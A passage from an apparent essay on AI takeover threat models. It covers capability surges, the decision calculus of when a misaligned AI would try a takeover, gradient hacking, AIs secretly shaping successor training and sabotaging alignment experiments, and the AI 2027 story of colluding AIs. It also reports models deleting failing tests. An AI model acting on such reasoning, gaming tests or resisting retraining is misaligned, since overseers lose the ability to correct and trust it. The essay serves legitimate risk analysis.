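In reality, developers would run short of chips or electricity long before the twentieth month, but the early part of the curve is still useful to forecasters. After one year the frontier has gained about four doublings instead of the usual three, a difference that could be mistaken for measurement error. About seven months later it has gained 12 doublings over the preceding year, enough to open a window in the earlier model if defenders lag by a year. A capability chart that looked nearly normal for the first year would therefore be weak evidence that no surge was coming.

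*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that research will speed up most where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This could favour attackers, since an AI might design a toxin in simulation while its antidote still has to go through clinical trials. Institutions would also struggle to keep up. If the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in ten years and politics had sped up with it, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If technology alone had sped up, which is closer to what a hospital would face, it would have been as if people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

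### One missing skill

Steady research progress could still produce a jump in capability. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts and differ mainly in size, with human brains three or four times larger. The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. AI could make a similar jump if it lacks a key ability, such as good long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and a developer supplies it. The supplement stresses that nobody knows which ability, if any, plays this role, or how close AI is to having it.

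This analogy shows that a small change can have a large effect, but it gives little indication of when. According to the supplement, AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, going by an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. That is five fourfold increases, each as large as the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's, and none of them left people behind the way chimpanzees were. Chimpanzees also had no way to use the new human abilities, whereas people can use AI to defend themselves against AI. In terms of the earlier model, chimpanzees are defenders who gain nothing from progress at the frontier.

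An AI needs only one workable plan to take over, but that plan might require several skills at once, so a single missing skill can block it. Suppose a plan needs hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, each at a level of at least 12. The frontier AI has 14 for hacking, 13 for persuasion and 6 for planning, so the plan is out of reach. If a discovery raises its planning to 12 within a month, the plan becomes possible even though the other skills have hardly changed.

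Defenders may benefit from the wait for the last skill. They can study the hacking and persuasion skills while the AI is still too poor a planner to use them for a takeover, and prepare for them. But those skills also keep improving during the wait, so the AI that learns to plan will be better at hacking than if all three skills had arrived together. The wait helps defenders only if they prepare faster than the other skills improve. They might also fail to notice a skill that nobody was testing for.

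A writer on the forum LessWrong argues that steady progress can create danger suddenly, even if no missing piece is discovered. Chess engines have improved by about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years (Elo ratings predict how often one player beats another). According to Andy Jones of Anthropic, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90%. The standard Elo formula gives a slower change, because going from a 90% score to a 10% score takes about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. Even so, most of the change in who wins happens during a small part of a much longer period of improvement.

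But grandmasters were barely improving. If they had gained 25 points a year by training with engines, the same change would have taken about 31 years, and if they had gained 50 it would never have happened. The chess record is therefore good evidence that danger can appear suddenly when the threshold is fixed, but weaker evidence that it can do so when defenders improve too.

The same writer's other example is programming. In about nine months of 2025, AI agents went from somewhat useful to doing much of the work of software development, without any obvious new method behind the change. Anyone with a subscription could use the improved agents, including the people who repair software for banks. The agents would have given attackers a jump in capability relative to defenders only if attackers had adopted them much faster, and the example doesn't show whether they did.

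### Models that stay inside the company

People outside an AI company usually learn what a new model can do when the company announces it. If a company uses its best model privately for six months, outsiders are one and a half doublings behind at the ordinary pace, and seven and a half behind during a surge of 15 doublings a year. Progress that may look smooth to the company's staff looks like a jump to everyone else when the model is released, and defenders start preparing only then.

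Alexander expects something like this on a larger scale. He gives a median of four years between the first AI capable of nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses even human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. His median for AI actually doing half of knowledge work is ten years from the same start. He therefore predicts that superhuman AI will usually arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. In his most likely scenario, human-level AI arrives in 2031 and a much stronger superintelligence appears in the late 2030s, first in the laboratories and soon afterwards elsewhere.

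This supports a long lag, though the one that matters for takeover may be shorter than ten years. An accountancy firm has little reason to adopt AI quickly, while an intelligence agency or a large software company could do so years before the average employer. Slow adoption may also delay the point at which an AI could take over. Alexander's median for the point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, is also ten years after human-level AI. He thinks reaching that point probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or a stronger superintelligence that has spread to some unknown extent. If so, a brilliant AI confined to one laboratory could still be below the takeover threshold, because it would have little to take control of.

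Confinement has already failed with weaker systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in one of OpenAI's own tests, so their victims could not have prepared by studying a released product. Early access helps defenders only once the company shares the model. In the months before that, someone outside the company needs to know what it has built, which is one reason METR's access to Anthropic's offices and tools could be valuable.

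### Several years of human-level AI

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if takeoff is slow, AI will have a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems will change the economy before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky (2021) objected to this wording. "Sooner" here means relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, and he thought that date depended on one's view of how intelligence scales. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present.

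The argument resumed in August 2025, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI, on LessWrong. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to spend long near the level of the best human scientists, because computers are much faster than brains, developers can redesign software quickly, and adding computing power is far easier than evolving a larger skull. It also cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

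Greenblatt replied that the general claim was false for Go, chess, essay writing and programming. A defender of the essay's main point conceded that the wording was hyperbolic. He noted that about eight years passed between the first Go programs that could play at all well, around 2009, and programs far beyond any human, and that the same change took about 40 years in chess. For Go, MIRI counts from when AI could nearly match a professional, while its critics count from when AI became useful. The critics' starting point is better for a takeover threshold, because defenders can begin using an AI as soon as it is good enough to help them.

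Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in the comments on *The Problem* that the world will be better prepared for superintelligence if AIs about as good as humans at programming, AI research and computer security exist for several years before far stronger ones. People will have noticed that AI is a huge deal. They will be able to study misaligned behaviour in AIs too weak to take over, use AIs for alignment research, and perhaps use the weaker AIs to guard the stronger ones. The human-level AIs might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably control them. He estimates that a three-year window of this kind makes takeover about three times less likely.

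Shlegeris offered no calculation for the factor of three. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. If the chance of takeover were also 90% without a three-year window, having one would reduce it to 30%, and someone who thought the window as likely as not would estimate 60%. Shlegeris put the overall chance of takeover at about 35%. Much of the gap between his estimate and MIRI's could therefore come from disagreement about whether the window will occur, even if they agreed about how to align a superintelligence.

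The following month, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Shlegeris (2025) saw a gap in its reasoning. He was sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with current methods, in a world like today's, would be a catastrophe. But to conclude that a superintelligence will be a catastrophe when it is actually built, the book also needs to assume either that the world will still look like today's or that the differences won't matter. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second assumption but barely mention it in the book.

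### Whether people would use the time

Several replies granted that such a period might exist but doubted that it would help. One contributor to *The Problem* thought the hopeful stories were individually far-fetched and likely to fail together, so that adding up their separate chances would be too reassuring. Aaron Scher, commenting on Shlegeris's review, compared current alignment research to alchemy. On his reading, Shlegeris hopes that AI will help researchers get from alchemy to a moon landing that works on the first attempt, in about three years. After some thought, Scher called this "only moderately crazy", but he said that people hearing about the plan should be very worried.

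The window might also be shorter than three years. Another critic of the essay argued only for more than six months to a year in which AIs are very helpful for safety work. A window of six months to a year would be shorter than the 15 months of preparation in the earlier example of adaptation buffers, so institutions such as hospitals might contribute almost nothing before it ended. A few hundred safety researchers at AI companies could start using it much sooner if their employers gave them the AIs and computing power.

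Yudkowsky objected that in 2025 Anthropic's Sonnet models were sometimes deleting the tests that their code failed instead of fixing the code, and he asked where the worldwide halt was. Shlegeris answered that he was disputing the narrower claim that gradual progress would leave no opportunity to learn by trial and error. He expected companies to be much more reckless than they should be.

Companies have since provided evidence for both. OpenAI's pause after the September 2026 incident led to repairs, but it lasted only 11 days and did not stop other companies. People are using some of their time, but far too little for us to assume that three years of human-level AI would bring three years of careful work.

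One possible source of pressure is the AI itself. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) argues that the last AI before superintelligence would understand the risks and could warn its developers. This is plausible if that AI is honest. It is less clear whether the warning would change anything, since developers have already received many warnings from people.

### The dragon

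*The Problem* also argues that many alignment problems won't appear while AI is too weak to be dangerous, so developers must solve them on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks this holds however fast AI improves. In the comments, he asked readers to imagine raising a dragon in a city. The owners can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but once it could burn the city, their methods have to work on an animal they have never tested them on. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, or there are a hundred dragons with different owners, there is still a first time when a mistake would be fatal.

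Shlegeris agreed that no method can remove all the risk of that step, but he didn't think this showed that the step would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody tested it there. Whether it works depends on whether the change in conditions affects what was tested. He thought the change was most dangerous if the AI was already working against its developers, because it would then behave well while it was too weak to win.

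He therefore distinguishes the capability level at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If plotting starts much later, people will already have had help with alignment from trustworthy AIs more capable than themselves. If it starts much earlier, people can catch weak AIs plotting and test remedies. The worst case is that the two levels are close together, which he sees no strong reason to expect.

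The gap people need between the start of plotting and the takeover threshold depends on the speed of progress and on the defences. If AIs start plotting six doublings below the present threshold, people have two years to study the problem at three doublings a year, but less than five months during a surge of 15 doublings a year. If defences rise half as fast as the frontier, with no lag, people have four years instead of two at the slower rate. A jump in capability can therefore undo Shlegeris's argument, while defensive adoption strengthens it.

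Developers could also skip the interval by testing in large steps. In the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company suddenly runs its AI, Sable, on vastly more chips. Shlegeris thought that a real company would increase the number gradually. Vaniver, commenting on his review, replied with the example of runs on 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 chips. If the worrying behaviour starts at 40,000, it can't be seen before the last run, when the AI may be able to hide it. If the AI learned to hide it at 100,000 chips, a company that started at 200 and doubled the number each time would have one chance to notice, at 51,200. Vaniver questioned whether even doubling would be cautious enough, and it wouldn't be if the AI learned to hide the behaviour at 45,000.

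Yudkowsky also gave rough numbers for this step. In his example, two dozen things change when AI becomes able to win. Developers notice early signs of 12, deliberately provoke six more in the laboratory, and miss the last six. Two thirds of their solutions survive the changes they missed, but the other third fail and everyone dies. Shlegeris asked why so many things would change between the two conditions, since machine learning doesn't normally have many massive discontinuities. Another participant expected the changes to arrive mostly one at a time if progress were gradual.

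A third commenter pointed out that losing a third of the solutions is fatal only if people need all of them. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of still working. If they fail independently, an AI company that needs all three to stop the AI has a 30% chance of succeeding, while a company that needs only one has a 96% chance. But if the same unforeseen change would defeat every safeguard, both companies have a 67% chance. An AI that is trying to get past the safeguards is likely to look for a weakness they share.

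The dragon argument is right that testing weak AIs can't reproduce the moment when an AI really could take over. One commenter compared this to a satellite whose "test mode" and "launch mode" run different software, and whose engineers are only allowed to test the first. Developers might try to fool an AI with a realistic fake opportunity to take over, but a very capable AI may recognise it as fake.

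The argument also assumes that the dragon eventually becomes stronger than the city. This might not happen if the threshold moves, because the city's army grows too. In the earlier model, if defenders get all of the frontier's progress a year late, steady growth never opens a window and the fatal test never comes. But an army that keeps pace with a superintelligence would have to consist largely of AIs, so the city would depend on its own dragons, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind with his hundred dragons. People still have to align the defensive AIs, and their first critical try at this comes when they hand over the defences.

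### How smooth progress has been

Most public measures of general ability have risen steadily. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has increased by about 15 points a year since 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 were roughly on that trend. An index that combines many benchmarks tends to smooth out a sudden gain in one skill, so it is better at detecting a broad jump in ability than the arrival of a single missing skill. It also covers only models that Epoch AI can test, which leaves out models that companies were using privately.

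Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation made up of interactive environments that humans can solve, show a far more abrupt change. The best AI score rose from about 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026 to 62.7% in early September, with the same standard software around the model. Much of this gain reflects saturation of the benchmark. If many of its tasks are of similar difficulty, a steadily improving model will quickly go from failing nearly all of them to solving most, much as chess engines overtook grandmasters. The model that scored 62.7% reached 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. This is a small example of a missing piece outside the model, and defenders who bought the model could also use such software.

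AISI's measurements are closer to a route to takeover. In 2026 the institute found that the newest models scored above both trends it had estimated earlier for its hacking tasks. A jump on the computer route would produce this kind of faster gain on the attacker's side. But the tests mostly have no defenders and can't show how much of the gain had reached the owners of real systems by then.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. A surge caused by AI speeding up AI research would show first inside an AI company. But the evidence is mixed, because METR had found roughly a doubling at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. A company's measurement of its own pace also involves a lot of judgement. In the example where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the pace of progress doubles after about ten months and the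 window opens about nine months later, so a measure of pace would give more warning than a capability chart. The lack of a doubling by September is decent evidence that no such surge was far advanced, but it can't rule out one that had just begun.

Slow adoption could open a window even if all these measures stayed on trend. A commenter on Shlegeris's review noted in September 2025 that AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without yet having much larger economic effects. He took this as a sign that Yudkowsky and Soares's picture, in which AI arrives in a world it has barely changed, was more plausible than it had been four years earlier. Adoption has spread since then, but each new model also raises the level defenders have to reach.

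None of these measurements compares the newest AI with the defences of the same month. AISI could come close by repeating its simulated attacks on company networks against defenders who use the AI that ordinary organisations had a year earlier. Defenders would be keeping up despite the lag if the newest models' success rate stayed level from one generation to the next, but if it rose sharply, AI would have jumped ahead relative to defenders, even if every general benchmark had stayed on its trend.

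## Whether a misaligned AI would act early or wait

Testing the newest AI against last year's defences could show whether a takeover is feasible, but not when a misaligned AI would attempt one, because the AI chooses when to act. It might wait for years after it first has a serious chance, or try while its chance is still poor. If it expects the takeover threshold to rise, it has less reason to wait.

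Suppose a misaligned AI has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 30% chance next year. By then its developers may have replaced it, retrained it or caught it. Let q be the chance that it is still in a position to act. The AI does better by acting now if

chance now > q × chance later.

Suppose an AI's takeover attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 30% chance next year, and q is the probability that the AI will still be able to act next year. If q is 30%, waiting gives it a 0.3 × 30% = 9% chance of success, so it acts now. If q is 50%, waiting gives it a 15% chance, so it waits. The two options are equally good when q is one in three. If defenders improve in the meantime, so that next year's chance is only 15%, q has to be at least 67% to justify waiting. If next year's chance is 8%, the AI does better to act now even if nobody would ever replace it.

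The same calculation works over several years. Suppose the AI's chance of success is 30% after one year, 50% after two and 60% after three.

| Years waited | Chance if it tries | Overall chance, q = 30% a year | Overall chance, q = 50% a year | Overall chance, q = 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | **10%** | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 9% | **15%** | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 4.5% | 12.5% | **24.5%** |
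| 3 | 60% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 20.6% |

Even the most secure of these AIs acts after two years, despite a 50% chance of failure, because waiting a third year would raise its chance of success by only ten percentage points and carry a 30% risk of losing the opportunity.

An AI that nobody replaces loses nothing by waiting if the takeover threshold is fixed, but it can fall behind a rising threshold because a finished model doesn't improve at the pace of the frontier. In the earlier model, if half of frontier progress reaches defenders, the threshold rises by 1.5 doublings a year. An AI that starts one doubling above the threshold falls below it after eight months, unless it gains money, copies or access fast enough to make up the difference.

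### What could end an AI's chance

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several ways an AI could miss its opportunity. Further training might change its goals, which from its point of view could be as bad as deletion if the new goals were very different. Developers might also align it or replace it with a better model. According to the post, an AI would weigh this "goal decay" against how much waiting would improve its chances, much as in the table. The first takeover attempt may therefore come from a weaker AI than people expect, perhaps one still below human level at many tasks.

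An AI could reduce the pressure to act early by protecting its goals from training. The post discusses "gradient hacking", in which an AI manipulates its own training so that its goals survive. If that is easier than taking over the world, the prospect of further training gives the AI no reason to hurry. Greenblatt describes another way in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. AIs that do most of the work at an AI company could secretly interfere with the training of later models, so that the later models are aligned with those AIs instead of the company.

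The relevant q is therefore the chance that something with the AI's goals will be able to act. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of avoiding replacement, and any replacement has an even chance of having the same goals. Then q is 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, or 65%, and waiting in the first example is worth 19.5%. If each generation of AI tends to inherit its goals from the last, each has less reason to act early.

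Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Greenblatt, suggested that a model might act early because it expected to be replaced by models with other goals. Greenblatt thought the strongest reasons for acting early were worry about other AIs, worry that people would get organised, and impatience. People might get organised by extracting enough useful work from the AIs, including safety research, or by reacting strongly once alarmed. An impatient AI might want to reach the stars sooner than cautious humans would allow.

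Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has modelled the worry about other AIs. In a simplified version, an AI's overall chance of taking over is its chance of beating people, divided by the number of AIs that would then fight over the world. Suppose its chance of beating people starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs grows by half. The overall chance keeps improving, so the AI waits about seven years, until it is almost sure of beating people, and then acts. If the growth rates are swapped, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so the AI does best by attacking immediately, even if its chance of beating people starts at 0.1%. The writer therefore expects slowly improving AIs to launch a stream of doomed attacks. The model assumes that every AI wants the whole world for itself, which the writer doesn't necessarily believe.

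### An advantage that might not last

A critic of Barnett applied similar reasoning to misaligned AIs as a group. People now hold most of the world's wealth and political power. If they learned to align AI reliably, misaligned AIs would have no competitive advantage over them, and powerful AI could help people learn this quickly. So if misaligned AIs get a big edge over humans, they may suspect it is temporary and they need to use it fast. The critic thought this could also make a takeover violent, because a large transfer of power is hard to negotiate quickly and an AI that opens negotiations gives up the element of surprise.

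Barnett, who expects AIs to hold each other in check, rejected the premise. He expects many competing people, companies and AIs that don't divide clearly into two sides, rather than a unified group of misaligned AIs. If AIs came to share a grievance, for instance because the law excluded them, he would give them legal rights to reduce their motive to revolt. The critic doubted that people would do this in time. If AIs could own property but not take part in politics, and they acquired over 95% of the world's capital within a few years, governments might well tax it away or seize it. AIs that expected to be replaced might not wait for a settlement. Barnett agreed that this was a problem and thought it a much stronger argument for a sudden, violent takeover than the others he had been answering.

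His point about unity also bears more on the size of an attempt than on its timing. Suppose that lacking allies cuts the AI's chance of success from 10% to 4% now and from 30% to 12% next year. The break-even q is still one in three. But an AI without allies also can't count on anyone to pursue its goals after it is replaced, which lowers q. Disunity could therefore produce attempts that are earlier and weaker.

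### When failure is possible and peace is worth something

All these comparisons assume that the AI gets nothing unless it takes over. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) includes the value of continuing under human control. In one example, an AI earns one unit of reward at each step while it runs, values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, and faces a 1% chance per step that people will shut it down. Staying cooperative is worth about 50 units. Taking over is worth about 99, minus the cost of doing it, so the AI takes over unless the cost exceeds about 49. Since conditions never change in this model, the AI acts either immediately or never. If the threshold moves, an attempt that isn't worthwhile today might be worthwhile next year, or the reverse.

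Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended the AI's existence, the AI would need a better than 51% chance of success to justify trying, even with no other penalty for the attempt. But if the chance of a shutdown were 10% per step, staying cooperative would be worth only about nine units, and a chance of success just over 9% would be enough. A higher risk of shutdown therefore makes the AI more willing to attempt a takeover. According to Saklakov, people who understand that an AI has nothing to lose will try to shut it down first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that each side may have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

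In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) breaks the AI's incentives into five factors: the value of its best peaceful option (the "best benign alternative"), the value of the world it would control after a takeover, its reluctance to do what the takeover requires, its chance of success, and how much it dislikes failing. The AI must also care about outcomes far enough ahead to gain from a takeover. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a month.

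Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth nothing and its best peaceful option is worth 20. A takeover attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. If failure is worth −20, for example because people would destroy everything the AI had built, the threshold rises to 33%. If the takeover would wreck much of what the AI wanted to control, so that success is worth only 50, the threshold is 40% even if failure is worth nothing. An AI that is 95% sure of winning would attempt a takeover in all three cases.

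*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic cases for AI risk rely heavily on the AI being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore the prospect of failure. If it is reluctant to lie or kill, it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it counts as lying or killing. An AI with one narrow route and a modest chance of success has to weigh all five factors, and training it to be reluctant to take that route might be enough to stop it.

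The peaceful option also affects the timing. In the first example, with q at 30%, the AI acted now because a 10% chance of success now beat a 9% chance from waiting. Now suppose it also has a peaceful option worth 20, which it keeps even after developers replace it, perhaps because they have promised to respect some of its wishes. Acting now is worth 10, never trying is worth 20, and waiting to see whether it gets its 30% chance next year is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23. So the AI waits, and if its chance next year turns out to be below 20%, it never tries.

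A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected AIs to value their best peaceful option at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. Barnett, by contrast, expects AIs to trade and work within the law, partly because war is wasteful and risky. He adds that an AI strong enough to defeat people easily has little to fear from them. A critic replied that the losses from a war on Earth would be negligible to an AI that could go on to use the energy of whole stars. People could still threaten the AI indirectly by building new AIs with other goals.

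A rising threshold may itself make the peaceful option less attractive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on an argument from research on war that a party growing in power can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining party may prefer to fight while it can. Mohseni expects humans to be the declining party, but if defences improve faster than a particular AI does, the AI has reason to doubt people's promises. Legal rights of the kind Barnett proposes would help only if the AI believed that people would still respect them after it had lost its leverage.

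### Early attempts as warnings

Because the AI chooses when to act, the date of its first takeover attempt can differ from the date when a takeover becomes feasible. If "a serious chance" means 25%, an AI that acts with a 10% chance of success tries before the frontier reaches the threshold, and it fails nine times out of ten. The AI with q at 50% waits. It takes over in 15% of cases, tries and fails in 35%, and in the other 50% people replace it without learning that it was misaligned. Lowering q from 50% to 30% makes the AI act early, which reduces the chance of a takeover from 15% to 10% and raises the chance of a failed attempt that people might notice from 35% to 90%.

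Greenblatt wants to put AIs in a position where they must either act aggressively early or let people get enough useful work out of them. Like Shlegeris, he thinks people could learn from the AIs they catch, and he would also use those AIs as evidence of danger. This works if protection improves faster than capability, so that an AI can see its chances shrinking. If capability improves faster, the AI can wait.

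Early attempts are less reassuring inside a danger window. The earlier model gave a one-year window a risk of 3.6%, assuming a one in five chance of misalignment and a constant hazard rate. But a constant rate is a poor assumption for a misaligned AI that knows the window will close. If its chance of success peaks at 50% during the window and it would get nothing from peace, it will try, and the risk is about 10% for a window of any length that leaves it time to carry out its plan. Shortening the window therefore helps much less against such an AI.

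A failed takeover attempt is useful only if people respond well. *Can the AI afford to wait?* asks how people would prevent better attempts after defeating the first. If developers just delete every AI that acts early, the misaligned AIs that remain will be the patient ones. The writer who modelled rival AIs adds that an AI that wanted to slow the development of new AIs might frighten people by provoking a competitor into a limited attack. People would then learn about the competitor rather than the AI that provoked it.

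### Patient AIs and mistaken ones

In the story Greenblatt considers most plausible, the AIs make no early takeover attempt. They "just chill", sabotage alignment experiments so that the results look good, and meanwhile help to cure diseases and build up industry. They act openly only if people become an obstacle, and by then AIs may run the armies. This story is a serious objection to the idea that a rising threshold brings warnings. If the patient AI is one of the defenders, adoption can raise the threshold for outsiders while lowering it for that AI, which then has a strong reason to encourage adoption.

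Carlsmith's earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), considers an AI that performs well while it waits for a chance to escape. People could keep benefiting from its work as long as monitoring and security were strong enough to stop it from escaping.

Forecasters can't infer much from a period without incidents, since a misaligned AI that was waiting to act would look like an aligned one. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has modelled the contest between people who look for subversive behaviour and AIs that try to hide it, partly because researchers disagree about whether the important problems will become visible in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success at alignment could make governments and companies complacent.

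Carlsmith's framework also assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly accurately. Suppose an AI believes it has a 25% chance of taking over when the true figure is 5%, and its peaceful option is worth 20. It attempts a takeover, though it would have stayed peaceful had it known the true figure. Its mistake therefore creates a 5% risk of takeover and a 95% chance of a warning. A moving threshold makes this error more likely, because an AI learns about the world largely from training data that end on some date, so it may know last year's defences better than today's. It could also judge today's defences correctly but fail to foresee how fast they will improve, in which case it waits too long and misses its opportunity without giving a warning.

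Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about how common such errors would be. One expected some AIs to break out too early and others to wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational. The first replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because its training might not have selected for reasoning well about them.

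Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that war becomes more likely when the two sides can't measure each other's strength, and that AI capabilities are hard to measure. He recommends better measurement and limits on how fast capabilities improve. If AIs could see the results of those measurements, fewer of them would make hopeless takeover attempts, which would spare people some damage but also give them fewer warnings. Publishing the date of a planned security upgrade, by contrast, gives any misaligned AI a reason to act before then. That is useful if current defences would defeat an attempt, and dangerous if they wouldn't.

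## AI 2027 and the objection that it holds the rest of the world still

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed takeover scenario featuring a patient AI of this kind, which acts openly only once nobody can stop it. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI trustworthy, and in the other it races ahead and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Critics of the racing ending have objected that the leading AI improves enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change. A fixed takeover threshold has the same weakness.

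### The racing ending

In the AI 2027 scenario, the company OpenBrain has an AI in March 2027 that can do the work of its best programmer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By August AI can do every mental task in AI research as well as the best people, by November it is vastly better than them, and in December it is superintelligent. In March the company's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI, and in September 50 times as fast.

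In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that a model called Agent-4 is working against them. With DeepCent only two months behind, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 might be able to launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through ordinary politics. It gives officials excellent advice and lobbies for more autonomy, and in 2028 the US military deploys it with fewer humans in the loop. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned and makes the same arguments in Beijing. The two AIs reach a secret agreement, and in 2029 both governments accept their proposal to replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. In mid-2030, to clear the land people live on, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological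 weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

Defenders outside the two companies play a small part. Early in 2027, China cuts its largest computing site's outside connections, and American cyberattacks do the site no serious immediate harm. In July, the other American companies are about six months behind OpenBrain. Britain's AI Security Institute never sees the new models because OpenBrain promised to share only those it releases. The United States gives its closest allies limited access to one model in August. During the arms race of 2028 and 2029, the rest of the world watches in horror.

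The two leading countries in *AI 2027* do improve their defences, building missile interceptors and small drones that hunt smaller ones, but misaligned AIs design and run these defences. The takeover threshold falls because officials and generals give Agent-5 access that it would otherwise have to steal. The takeover also comes long before the biological attack. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of keeping control, so a defence ready in 2029 might save lives but would probably be too late to prevent the takeover.

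### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario's leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while other people's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's forecast that cures for cancer and even ageing will exist by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he does not argue about dates or about whether superintelligence is dangerous by default.

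Buterin proposes defending against biological weapons with cleaner indoor air, devices that tell people within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He suggests that these could cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 altogether, which he thinks would stop even measles. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 leaves between 0.7 and 1, so an outbreak would die out or barely sustain itself. But the factor of 3 depends on people learning that they are infected, and the weapon in the scenario spreads quietly. Without that factor, each case still causes two or three more. Buterin therefore also wants sensors that detect unknown viruses in the environment, and his calculation depends on them working.

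He doesn't expect people to win a biological war cleanly, and his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). He thinks a high probability of partially failing would be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an AI that already has most of what it wants attacks only if it is very likely to win. Such deterrence could keep people alive without giving them back control.

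Buterin says these defences need three conditions. Local authorities that aren't all puppets of Consensus-1 must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to disable every country's defences by hacking, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier or choose a mixture of local and open-source technology. He disagrees with pessimists, who often assume the other two are hopeless.

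He expects defenders to beat hackers in the end, once developers can use AI to search their own code for flaws before they release it. Some flaws would remain because human intentions are hard to specify, and because companies would use part of the gain to write more code instead of safer code. He doesn't think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. His evidence includes a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, which deserves little weight because he took it from a survey by an AI research tool. A better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot produce secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. This makes secure software plausible by 2030, but it doesn't show that power companies would have installed it, or that the AIs writing it would want it to be secure.

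Buterin wants to counter persuasion with less centralised media and a personal AI that runs on the user's own device and checks what other AIs tell the user. The personal AI could be somewhat weaker than the AI doing the persuading. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links is an early example. Buterin accepts that getting everyone to use such tools within the scenario's timetable would be very hard. But if everything important happens within one election cycle, protecting only politicians, civil servants and some company staff might be enough.

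Buterin concludes that slowing AI down is still good, because a civilisation with ten years to prepare is safer than one with three. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware but worries that military projects would get an exemption. He thinks defence is unrealistic mainly in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore considers it risky to oppose open models on principle, or to help one American company beat China. He wants other people to have capable AI without anyone speeding up the frontier. These goals can conflict, since attackers can use a published model too. He calls his own arguments speculative.

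### Who would own the defences

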